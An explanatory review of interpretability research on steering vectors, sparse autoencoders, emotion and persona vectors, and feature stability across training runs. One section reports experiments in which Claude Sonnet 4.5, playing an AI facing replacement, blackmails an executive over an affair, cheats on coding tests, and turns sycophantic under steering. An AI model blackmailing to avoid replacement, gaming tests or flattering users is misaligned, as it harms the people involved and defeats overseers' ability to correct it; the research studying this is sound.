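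Their argument uses the Jacobian J, a table of how fast each output logit changes with each number in the activation. For a small steering strength α,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where o(h) is the list of logits for activation h. Now take a vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. All such vectors form the null space of J. Adding one of them to v leaves the approximate output unchanged, since

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

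In the simplest case, an activation has two numbers and the output depends only on the first. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) then have identical effects, although the cosine between them is about 0.2. In general, the null space has d − rank(J) dimensions, where d is the number of entries in an activation and rank(J) is the number of independent directions that affect the output.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They used existing classifiers to score the steered text and compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. They treated scores as equivalent when d was below 0.2.

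In the main test, they added random vectors of length 1, perpendicular to v, using ten for each trait. The average size of Cohen's d between steering with and without the addition was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They also compared the difference of means with a principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but Cohen's d was never above 0.26.

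### What the tests leave open

The proof treats J as a single matrix, but J depends on the input. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the output depends only on the first for one prompt and only on the second for another. The null spaces for the two prompts then share only the zero vector. Under the paper's definition, two vectors are equivalent only if they give the same output for every prompt at every strength. The proposition therefore needs nonzero directions that have no effect on the output for any prompt, and the proof doesn't show that any exist.

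To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions in which activations vary noticeably across 200 prompts. They found between 57 and 139 and concluded that most of the space has no effect on the output. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 independent directions, so this method would give a large null space for any network with thousands of dimensions. The method also measures how much activations vary rather than how much they affect the output. A direction in which activations vary little may still have a strong effect when someone pushes them along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown that the directions with little variation are the same as those with no effect.

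The random additions may also have been too small to test much, because they had length 1 regardless of the length of v. If v had length 10, for instance, the altered vector would still have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original.

Another experiment avoids this problem by making the addition as long as v. The table shows how far steering moved the next-token logits from their unsteered values, and how much further the addition moved them.

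| Trait | Qwen, steering | Qwen, addition | Llama, steering | Llama, addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

Adding a random perpendicular vector moved the logits 85% to 105% as much as the steering vector did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. These random vectors were therefore not in the null space, since a vector there would not move the logits.

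Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion because replacing v with a random vector of equal length moved the logits more than adding a perpendicular vector did. The ratio of the shift from adding to the shift from replacing was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama. But replacing v also changes the activation more. If v has length L, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length changes the activation by L, while replacing v with that vector changes it by √2 L, because it also removes v. If every direction affected the logits equally, the ratio would be 1/√2, or 0.71, which is about what they found in Qwen. The lower ratios in Llama show that v has more influence than a random direction, but they don't show that random directions have no influence.

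The table contradicts the claim that the outputs are the same, but the large shifts don't prove that the traits changed. Adding 10 to every logit would produce a large distance without changing any probability, and two texts can be equally formal but use different words.

Similar trait scores are also weak evidence of equivalence if both vectors have little effect. The most striking pair was for sentiment in Llama, with a cosine of −0.54 (an angle of 123 degrees) and a Cohen's d of 0.19. In the linear approximation, two such vectors can have equal positive effects if the direction with the most influence on sentiment lies between them, but at least one must be more than 60 degrees from that direction. Two vectors with almost no effect would also produce similar scores. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so reversing it would give a cosine of +0.54. Comparing both vectors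 and their reversed versions with no steering would help to distinguish these possibilities.

In a test across different kinds of prompt, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on prompts like those used to compute the vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers.

A weaker version of their argument holds despite these objections. Suppose a researcher measures only the average score for one trait. In the linear approximation, the effect of v on that score is g·v, where g lists how fast the average score changes with each number in the activation. Every v′ with g·v′ = g·v has the same effect, which leaves d − 1 dimensions undetermined. Measuring the score separately for each input rules out more candidates, because g differs between inputs and each input adds an equation. For example, the vectors for Braun and colleagues' seven prompt types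 were hard to tell apart by their average effects but much easier to tell apart by their effects on individual questions.

Vectors with different directions may also share the dimensions that produce their effect. For refusals, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that vectors from different methods acted through interchangeable circuits and agreed on a subset of important dimensions.

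*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, another version of Venkatesh and Kurapath's work, lists conditions that could make the vector unique, such as sparsity, statistical independence and consistency across layers. But a unique vector could still be mislabelled. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes an intervention on a subspace that corrected a model's wrong judgements about arithmetic statements by changing the model's prediction. The subspace had seemed to represent whether the statements were true, but on new examples a probe trained on it to detect truth performed at chance, while one trained to detect the model's prediction was always right. Further successful steering would not have revealed the error.

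### AxBench

Most of these experiments used multiple-choice questions or a handful of traits. AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on hundreds of concepts and on two separate tasks: detecting a concept in text and steering a model to write about it. Its concepts come from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary,

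h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and its strength zᵢ is zero for most features and never negative. Researchers usually get the labels by having a language model describe the texts on which a feature is active.

For steering, the model responds to ordinary instructions, such as a request for a poem, while the method under test pushes it towards an unrelated concept, such as baseball. A language model rates the response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

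3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single zero makes the score zero. A strong vector that makes the model output only the word "baseball" therefore scores zero.

Directions computed from labelled examples, including the simple difference of means, were best at detecting concepts. Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. A direction that detects a concept very well can therefore still be poor at steering a model towards it. SAE features were not competitive on either task.

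Prompting has an advantage here because developers train chat models to follow instructions. But whether the comparison is fair matters little to someone who only wants a model to mention baseball.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) later closed most of the gap for SAEs by selecting features according to their influence on the output. It reports that this influence is a good guide to how well a feature steers, while the texts that activate the feature are a poor one.

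Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the features' labels with tags that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They found the feature that best matched each tag, kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum, and chose a separate steering strength for each. In Gemma-2-9B-it, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra weights, but less well than prompting. The 100 random features they tested with existing labels performed about as poorly as in AxBench.

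Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered features by their influence on the output, but leaving out this filter made only a modest difference. Better labels can't explain all of the improvement, because the selected features also steered better than random ones when both sets kept their existing labels. The result covers selected features with broad, popular topics, so it shows that some features produce the concept on their label, but not that a typical feature does.

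### Looking for the concept inside the vector

If a steering vector represents a concept, its decomposition into SAE features should include the feature for that concept. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested this on 950 concepts from AxBench and a collection of security topics, using four ways of computing the vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT.

The feature matching a vector's concept was among the vector's 20 strongest features for at most 0.4% of concepts, or about four in 950. This rate was not significantly better than chance for any of the 20 combinations of method and layer. Vectors computed directly from activations overlapped with some features, but mainly ones for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on the output but were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

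Shukla concluded that successful steering doesn't show that a vector represents the concept. But the same result would follow if the features, rather than the vectors, were wrong, and there are several reasons to doubt the features.

If a label describes the texts that activate a feature but not what the feature does to the output, a steering vector may work well without containing that feature. In the experiments with Stack Exchange tags, steering with features worked much better with new labels, a new selection of features and separate steering strengths, though the results don't show how much the labels alone contributed. SAE features also differ between training runs, so an equally good dictionary may not contain the feature that researchers are looking for.

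Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are also poorly suited to breaking down steering vectors. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an SAE learns from activations, and a steering vector is not a typical activation. Suppose a feature has an average strength of 3 in the examples without the concept and 1 in those with it. The difference of means then contains −2 of that feature, but an SAE allows no negative strengths. It has to leave this part out or approximate it with other features, which may push the right one out of the top 20. Breaking down the activations of the two classes separately, then subtracting the average strengths, would avoid the problem.

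Comparing a vector with the model's word vectors, to see which tokens it makes more likely, can also fail to show what the vector does. *Steerable but Not Decodable* applied this method to function vectors and found that some steered the model with more than 90% accuracy but gave only an incoherent list of tokens. These vectors may change what later layers compute rather than directly encode an answer, in which case no list of words would describe them.

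When an SAE fails to recover the concept behind a steering vector, the fault may lie in the vector or in the SAE's features. A control in which the concept is known would help to tell which. One could steer a model with a single SAE feature that reliably produces its concept, then compute the difference in mean activations between the steered and unsteered model at a later layer. If the SAE for that layer failed to recover the concept from this difference, its failure on ordinary steering vectors would be weak evidence about what those vectors represent.

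## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Most of the steering vectors discussed so far were tested in only one or two ways. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested one set in many more ways in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They computed a vector for each of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chatbot model released by their employer, Anthropic. They found that some of these vectors changed how often the model cheated on tasks or blackmailed someone. They call such effects "functional emotions" and leave open whether the model feels anything.

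### From stories to vectors

The extraction had five steps, most of which guard against a particular error:

1. Have the model write 12 short stories for every combination of 171 emotion words and 100 topics, which makes 205,200 stories. The prompt forbids the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the vector can't simply represent that word.
2. Feed the stories back through the model and average each story's activations from the 50th token onwards. The first few sentences may not show the emotion yet.
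3. Average over the 1,200 stories for each emotion. Every emotion has the same topics, so the vector for "guilty" shouldn't represent evictions or lost jobs.
4. Subtract the mean over all 171 emotions. This removes what the stories have in common, such as being short fiction in Claude's style.
5. Record activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and find the top principal components that together explain half of their variance. Remove these components from each emotion vector, as Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from word vectors. This guards against features that vary a lot in any text, whatever its emotion.

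Without the last step, Sofroniew and colleagues saw larger fluctuations from token to token but reached the same qualitative results.

### Removing what varies in neutral text

The last step matters much more in some other models. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for eight emotions from labelled online comments, using two small Qwen2.5 models. Removing the neutral components raised the average AUROC for recognising an emotion from 0.62 to 0.88 in one model and from 0.61 to 0.89 in the other. In the layers they used, one component accounted for more than 99% of the variance in neutral text.

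A small example shows why this helps. Suppose an emotion shifts activations by (1, 2), and the two coordinates have independent noise with standard deviations of 20 and 1. Along the vector (1, 2), the average scores with and without the emotion differ by 5, but the noise has a standard deviation of about 20, so the AUROC is 0.57. Removing the first coordinate reduces the difference to 4 and the standard deviation of the noise to 2, which raises the AUROC to 0.92.

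Removing the shared noise can also change a vector's direction considerably. Khan and colleagues subtracted the average of the four negative emotion vectors from the average of the four positive ones, then compared the result with a sentiment direction derived from labelled tweets. In the smaller model, the removal raised the cosine similarity between the two from 0.08 to 0.72. It did not improve probes trained on all eight emotion scores, probably because a trained probe can cancel the noise itself.

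There is no standard rule for how much to remove. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) always removes ten components, while the half-variance rule removed only one in the Qwen models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the half-variance rule to Google's Gemma 2 27B. This removed 18% of the emotion vectors' variance and made little difference to how well they matched human ratings.

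### Emotions that nobody names

Sofroniew and colleagues first checked that the vectors work outside Claude's stories. They ran the model on a large collection of documents and chatbot conversations, and the passages with the highest projections onto each vector illustrated the corresponding emotion.

Looking only at the highest-scoring examples is a lenient test. In Gemma, Hollowell found that the top token for about half of the 171 vectors was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word such as "the", compared with 66% for random directions. Eight of the ten vectors related to joy had the same top token, a digit in an anonymised name. The surrounding passages mostly fit the emotion, so a high score can help to find emotional text but doesn't show which word carries the emotion.

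The vectors also made words related to each emotion more likely in the model's output. The "desperate" vector promoted "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "guilty" vector promoted "guilt" and "conscience". Since the stories were supposed to avoid naming the emotion, the vectors must connect descriptions of behaviour with words for the emotion. To check whether the vectors also contained events from the stories, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model with them and asked what had just happened. The model didn't invent any such events.

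To rule out the possibility that the vectors were only responding to emotional words, the researchers wrote 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In the message for "desperate", the user has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. The researchers measured activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, and found that the vector for the intended emotion was generally highly active. The "loving" vector was active for all 12 messages, probably because the model was about to reply kindly.

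Hollowell could not reproduce this result in Gemma, where the intended emotion did not score highest for any of the 12 messages. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average score, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 of 171 for every message, but this correction came only after the original test had failed. The comparison also puts Gemma at a disadvantage, because Hollowell measured at the end of the user's message, where the vectors predict the reply less well.

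In the Tylenol test, the user feels great after taking a dose of the painkiller and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams increased the activation of the "terrified" vector in later layers but made no systematic difference in early layers. Only one digit changed and the user is happy in both versions, so the vector can't be responding to the wording or the user's stated mood. But it may represent danger rather than fear, an alternative that *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises in its title. Danger and fear are hard to separate because frightening situations are usually dangerous.

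### Preferences over 64 activities

To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to defrauding elderly people. The model chose between two activities at a time, in all 4,032 ordered pairs. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They also measured each vector's activation while the model read the name of each activity. The correlation between activation and Elo score was 0.71 for the "blissful" vector and −0.74 for the "hostile" vector.

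They then added a vector to the tokens of half the activities and left the others unchanged. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that previously won half of its comparisons would win 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with the original correlation between activation and preference, so the vectors that best predicted preferences also tended to have the largest effects on them.

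Much of the pattern across the 35 vectors could come from a single direction that runs from unpleasant to pleasant, so they don't amount to 35 separate confirmations. If steering affects the scores only through that direction, every pleasant emotion will raise them and every unpleasant one will lower them, however else the emotions differ. Consistent with this, a language model's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is correlated at 0.76 with how well that emotion's vector predicted preferences.

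The steering was also strong, at half the typical length of an activation. Across the 64 activities, the measured activations for "blissful" ranged only from −0.019 to 0.038. If these numbers are cosines, as in the test with implied emotions, the steering moved activations along the vector about nine times as far as the largest difference between two activities. At this strength, the model could misread the activity. When asked to describe defrauding elderly people, it wrote about "spreading happiness and creating wonderful memories". Part of the change in preferences may therefore come from misreading the options.

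The emotion vectors' correlations with preference were similar in all layers, but steering with the vectors had a strong effect only in the middle layers. A researcher who chose a layer only by how well its vectors predict preferences could therefore choose one where steering hardly works.

### Valence, arousal and the word list

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Sofroniew and colleagues found that the first two principal components of their 171 vectors roughly matched these dimensions. They had human ratings from a 1977 study for 45 of the emotions. Hollowell repeated the analysis on Gemma with 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, following the original procedure wherever Sofroniew and colleagues had described it. The last column of the table uses only Gemma's static token vectors, before any layer has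 processed the text.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma, layer 31 of 46 | Gemma, static token vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on first component | about 27% | 27% | 23% |
| Variance on second component | about 14% | 13% | 15% |
| Correlation of first component with valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Correlation of second component with arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

With only 45 emotions, the differences between Claude and Gemma are within sampling error. The last column shows that much of the arrangement comes from the choice of words in the stories. Sofroniew and colleagues expected this and treated the geometry as a sanity check. Arousal is the exception, since it was nearly absent from Gemma's static vectors and appeared only in later layers.

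Whether arousal appears as a separate component also depends on the list of emotions. When Hollowell repeated the principal component analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, arousal no longer matched the second component in two thirds of cases, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. This may explain why *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), which used 27 emotions in Llama and Qwen models, found no single component for arousal. It did recover a plane for valence and arousal when it fitted the directions to ratings.

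The vectors also depend on the list, because step 4 subtracts the mean. Suppose the average activations for joy, calm and fear have valences of 3, 1 and −4. Their mean is 0, so the vector for "calm" has a valence of +1. If delight, with a valence of 5, replaces fear, the mean becomes 3 and the vector for "calm" has a valence of −2, so steering with it would make the text less pleasant. A new list shifts all the vectors by the same amount, which changes their cosines but not the difference between any two of them. A long and varied list makes such shifts smaller.

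Emotion families are less stable than the main axes. Sofroniew and colleagues divided the vectors into ten groups with k-means clustering, including "Hostile Anger" and "Exuberant Joy". Hollowell ran the same method on Gemma's vectors with 50 random seeds and measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance. Agreement averaged 0.69 between two seeds and 0.66 between Gemma's groups and Claude's, so changing the model altered the groups only slightly more than changing the seed. The core members of the joy, anger and fear groups were the most stable, while words such as "bored" and "infatuated" often changed groups.

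### Whose emotion, and for how long

The direction for an emotion can depend on whether the current speaker or the other speaker in a dialogue has it. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write dialogues between a person and an AI, with a randomly chosen emotion for each. They then computed separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular, although the 171 emotions had a similar arrangement in both sets. The vectors differed little between human and AI speakers, or when the dialogue labelled the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

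The two sets also have different effects when used for steering. The vector for the speaker's own fear made the model express fear, while the vector for the other person's fear made it offer reassurance. The vector for the other person's anger was closest to the vectors for the speaker's own "sorry" and "guilty", with cosines of about 0.35, so it may represent a reaction to anger as well as the anger itself.

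Emotions that a speaker hides have yet another set of directions. The researchers extracted these from dialogues in which, for example, someone is desperate after missing a promotion but stays outwardly calm. These vectors had very low cosine similarity with the story-based ones, and steering with them made characters deny the emotion. Someone who monitored only the story-based "angry" vector could therefore miss anger that the text implies but doesn't express.

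The vectors also follow the current passage more than a character's lasting mood. At the colon before the reply, their activations had a correlation of 0.87 with those in the reply itself, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message. When a text described two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them, that person's emotion became active again. The model seems to look up an emotion when it is relevant instead of representing it at every token. (An emotion can also follow a curved path through a story, which a single vector can't describe.)

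Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which the speaker's emotion was sometimes hidden or unrelated to the topic. The classifier picked the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest contained little recognisable emotion, so they concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The model could still represent a lasting state nonlinearly, or reconstruct it from earlier tokens when needed.

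### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The most important tests concern misaligned behaviour. In one scenario, the model plays an AI system at a company and learns from emails that the company plans to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version so often recognised the scenario as a test that it did not blackmail anyone. In another experiment, the model was given a coding task whose tests it could pass only by cheating. The table gives results for one blackmail scenario and one coding task, with steering vectors 5% as long as a typical activation.

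| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The results were similar across seven coding tasks. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

For small changes, reversing a vector reverses its effect whatever the vector represents, so the opposite effects of steering in opposite directions are weaker evidence than they seem. Comparisons between emotions are more informative. Both the "happy" and "sad" vectors reduced blackmail, so the effect can't come from valence alone. The vectors for hidden emotions had little or no effect, so not every vector taken from emotional dialogues changes the rate of blackmail much. The published curves don't include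 random vectors of the same length, which would show how much of the effect any disturbance could produce.

Khan and colleagues did use random vectors, though for a much simpler task. They measured how steering changed the log odds that the Qwen models would label a tweet positive rather than negative. In the 3-billion-parameter model, steering with the difference between positive and negative emotions shifted the log odds by 1.21. Of 50 random vectors of the same length, the median shifted them by 0.14 and the strongest by 0.59. The emotion direction had a clearly larger effect than any of these, but 50 tries were enough to find a random vector with about half its effect.

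Khan and colleagues' removal experiment also shows why the size of a change matters. Removing the space spanned by the eight emotion vectors lowered the smaller model's accuracy on tweets by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random spaces of the same dimension. But it also changed the activations about six times as much as removing random spaces did, measured by squared length. Once they matched the size of the changes, removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by 2.4 points more than removing a random one in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger. For film reviews, the extra loss was 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

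It is also unclear how the "desperate" vector leads to blackmail. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* proposes that steering makes certain words more likely and that these words then change the model's behaviour. Some of Claude's transcripts fit this explanation, since steering away from "calm" produced panicked reasoning in capital letters. But steering towards "desperate" increased cheating without signs of emotion in the text, so steering probably doesn't act only through emotional wording.

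A vector that reduces one kind of misbehaviour can increase another. Steering toward "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating but made the model more sycophantic. Steering toward "happy" or "loving" also increased sycophancy. When a user believed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed, but the model steered toward "loving" called the supposed ability "a profound gift". Steering away from these emotions made the model needlessly harsh. A vector's label, such as "angry", also doesn't reliably predict the effect of stronger steering. Slight steering toward "angry" increased blackmail, but stronger steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company instead of using it for blackmail.

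### Other stories, layers and training

Each emotion has 1,200 stories, which is probably enough, since Scherbakov and colleagues got stable directions from 128 stories on each side. A greater concern is that Claude wrote all of the stories. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may favour stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion.

The best evidence on this question in Claude comes from comparing the story-based vectors with those for the current speaker in dialogues. On the 12 messages with implied emotions, one set accounted for 66% of the variation in the other, averaged over emotions, but the agreement was much lower for "loving" and "calm". A "calm" vector computed from dialogues might therefore not have the same effects in the blackmail and cheating experiments, where "calm" was one of the two main vectors.

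Arousal seems especially sensitive to the choice of stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations with human valence ratings of 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 in Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model. But according to Hollowell, the correlation with arousal in these models peaked at 0.17 to 0.21 with one collection of stories and 0.41 to 0.45 with another. Hollowell's study is the most careful replication of the geometry, with published vectors and checks of seeds, layers and word lists. But it doesn't test steering, and its stories also come from Claude, so it shows that another model arranges Claude's descriptions of emotions similarly.

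The relations between emotions are fairly stable across layers. Sofroniew and colleagues computed the cosines between emotion vectors in 14 layers of Claude and found a similar pattern from the early-middle layers onwards. In Gemma, Hollowell found a similarity of about 0.89 between layer 31 and the first 22 layers, and 0.999 within layers 27 to 34. The lower figure is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the static token vectors already reach 0.88. These comparisons also can't show whether each vector keeps its direction, since all the vectors could rotate together.

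Sofroniew and colleagues also applied the same vectors to Claude's base model. They found that post-training had increased the activation of emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and reduced that of "playful" and "enthusiastic". This comparison assumes that the vectors mean the same thing in both versions. Activations in the two versions had correlations of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones, but the researchers didn't recompute the vectors in the base model. Further training can rotate a direction, as Sturgeon and colleagues found for the truth direction, so the assumption could be wrong.

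### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in July 2025, represent character traits such as sycophancy. The contrast set is generated automatically. A language model is given a trait's name and a short description, and it writes several pairs of opposing instructions and a set of questions that could bring out the trait. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the persona vector is the difference between its mean activations over the answer tokens in the two cases.

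A persona vector therefore doesn't depend on a list of other traits, and it comes from the model's own behaviour rather than from stories about fictional characters. But it may also encode the wording of the instructions, as some of the steering vectors that Braun and colleagues studied probably did. Using several pairs of instructions reduces this risk. Because the procedure is automated, researchers can also use it to generate new instructions and questions for the same trait, compute a second vector from them, and check whether the two vectors have a high cosine similarity and similar effects.

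## Dictionary features across training runs

Nearly every direction discussed so far began with someone choosing a concept and collecting examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from unlabelled activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each one responds to. Some hoped this would produce a list of the features a network really uses. If it did, two SAEs trained on the same activations should produce the same list, even if they start from different random weights.

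### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

An SAE processes each activation h in three steps, and training improves the result:

1. The encoder computes one number per feature, W_enc h + b_enc. Each row of W_enc is a direction, so the encoder resembles thousands of linear probes working side by side.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of these numbers to zero. The TopK rule, for example, keeps only the k largest. What remains are the feature strengths z.
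3. The decoder adds up the vectors of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, to give the reconstruction ĥ.
4. Training adjusts all the weights, over many millions of activations, to minimise the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

In GPT-2, an activation has 768 numbers. A typical SAE for it might have 16,384 features and use 64 of them for any one activation. Another common type has no fixed k. It sets negative numbers to zero and adds a penalty on the total strength,

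loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …)

so that a feature is worth using only if it reduces the error enough. Researchers measure the quality of the reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 if ĥ always equals h.

The loss doesn't refer to concepts at all. It also has many local minima, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches.

### Matching two dictionaries

Features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Researchers therefore match features by the cosine between their decoder vectors. They either take each feature's best match or compute the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. The usual cut-off for a match is a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. This is far above chance, since a feature's best match among 16,384 random vectors in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.14.

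In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one part of a layer in Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared. In SAEs with 32,768 features for the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were. Most features had either a close counterpart or nothing similar.

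Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of features found in a single run. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap between runs fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or allowed more active features, and it rose with longer training. SAEs trained with a penalty on feature strength overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

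A feature that appears in only one run can still be meaningful. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it was active. The feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher who searches a single dictionary for a concept can therefore miss it because that run happened not to learn it.

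### Ninety-six dictionaries for GPT-2

Two runs show only whether a feature came back once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. For each feature in one SAE, they computed

reappearance rate = (number of other SAEs with a match) / 95

The average rate was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. They called a feature stable if its rate was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. In their comparison of SAE types, 52% of the features in such an SAE were stable and 10% were unstable.

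The two groups of features respond to different things. A language model described each feature based on texts that activated it, and the table shows word counts from the more accurate descriptions.

| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which a feature is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Descriptions containing "phrase" | 32% | 4% |
| Descriptions containing "substring" | 11% | 39% |
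| Typical example | "no longer" and similar negations | words that start with "Tor" |

The difference is so regular that GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much the features matter by setting some of the strengths to zero, rebuilding the activations, and feeding these back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features still changed the explained variance and the prediction of the next token much less than removing the stable ones, even though, at the frequencies in the table, it removed about 1.6 times as many activations. But both measures are averages over ordinary text, so a feature that is active on one token in 500 could matter a great deal on that token without affecting the average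 much.

Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The share also varied by layer; in GPT-2, it was 22% in layer 4 and 3% in layer 10.

### The same space with different axes

A feature can fail to reappear even if the new dictionary covers the same part of activation space. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region with the coordinate axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another SAE has a feature along (1, 1, 1). The length of (1, 1, 1) is √3, so its cosine with each axis is 1/√3, or 0.58. It fails the 0.7 threshold although it lies entirely within the region. A whole set of features can fail in this way. The vectors

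(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

are perpendicular to each other and span the same three dimensions as the axes, but none of them has a cosine above 0.67 with any axis. By the usual count, the two SAEs share nothing.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that unstable features in GPT-2 occupy a similar region of activation space in each run, even though the individual features don't recur. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features captured about as much of another run's unstable features as that run's own main directions did. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one run also worked almost equally well in another.

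However, the region is not small. Its effective number of dimensions was 59% to 65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80% for equally many stable features. A random subspace of 500 dimensions would contain 65% of the squared length of a typical vector, so some of the overlap between runs would occur by chance.

Sparsity should also decide between sets of axes in many cases. An activation along (1, 0, 0) needs one feature in the first dictionary above and three in the second, one of them with a negative strength that most SAEs don't allow. The ambiguity can persist only where no set of axes gives a clearly sparser description. To see whether this can happen when the true features are known, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while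 the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding many features into few dimensions is enough to cause instability. It doesn't show that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has this cause, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge. (Concepts that follow a curve could have a similar effect, because different sets of straight directions can approximate the same curve.)

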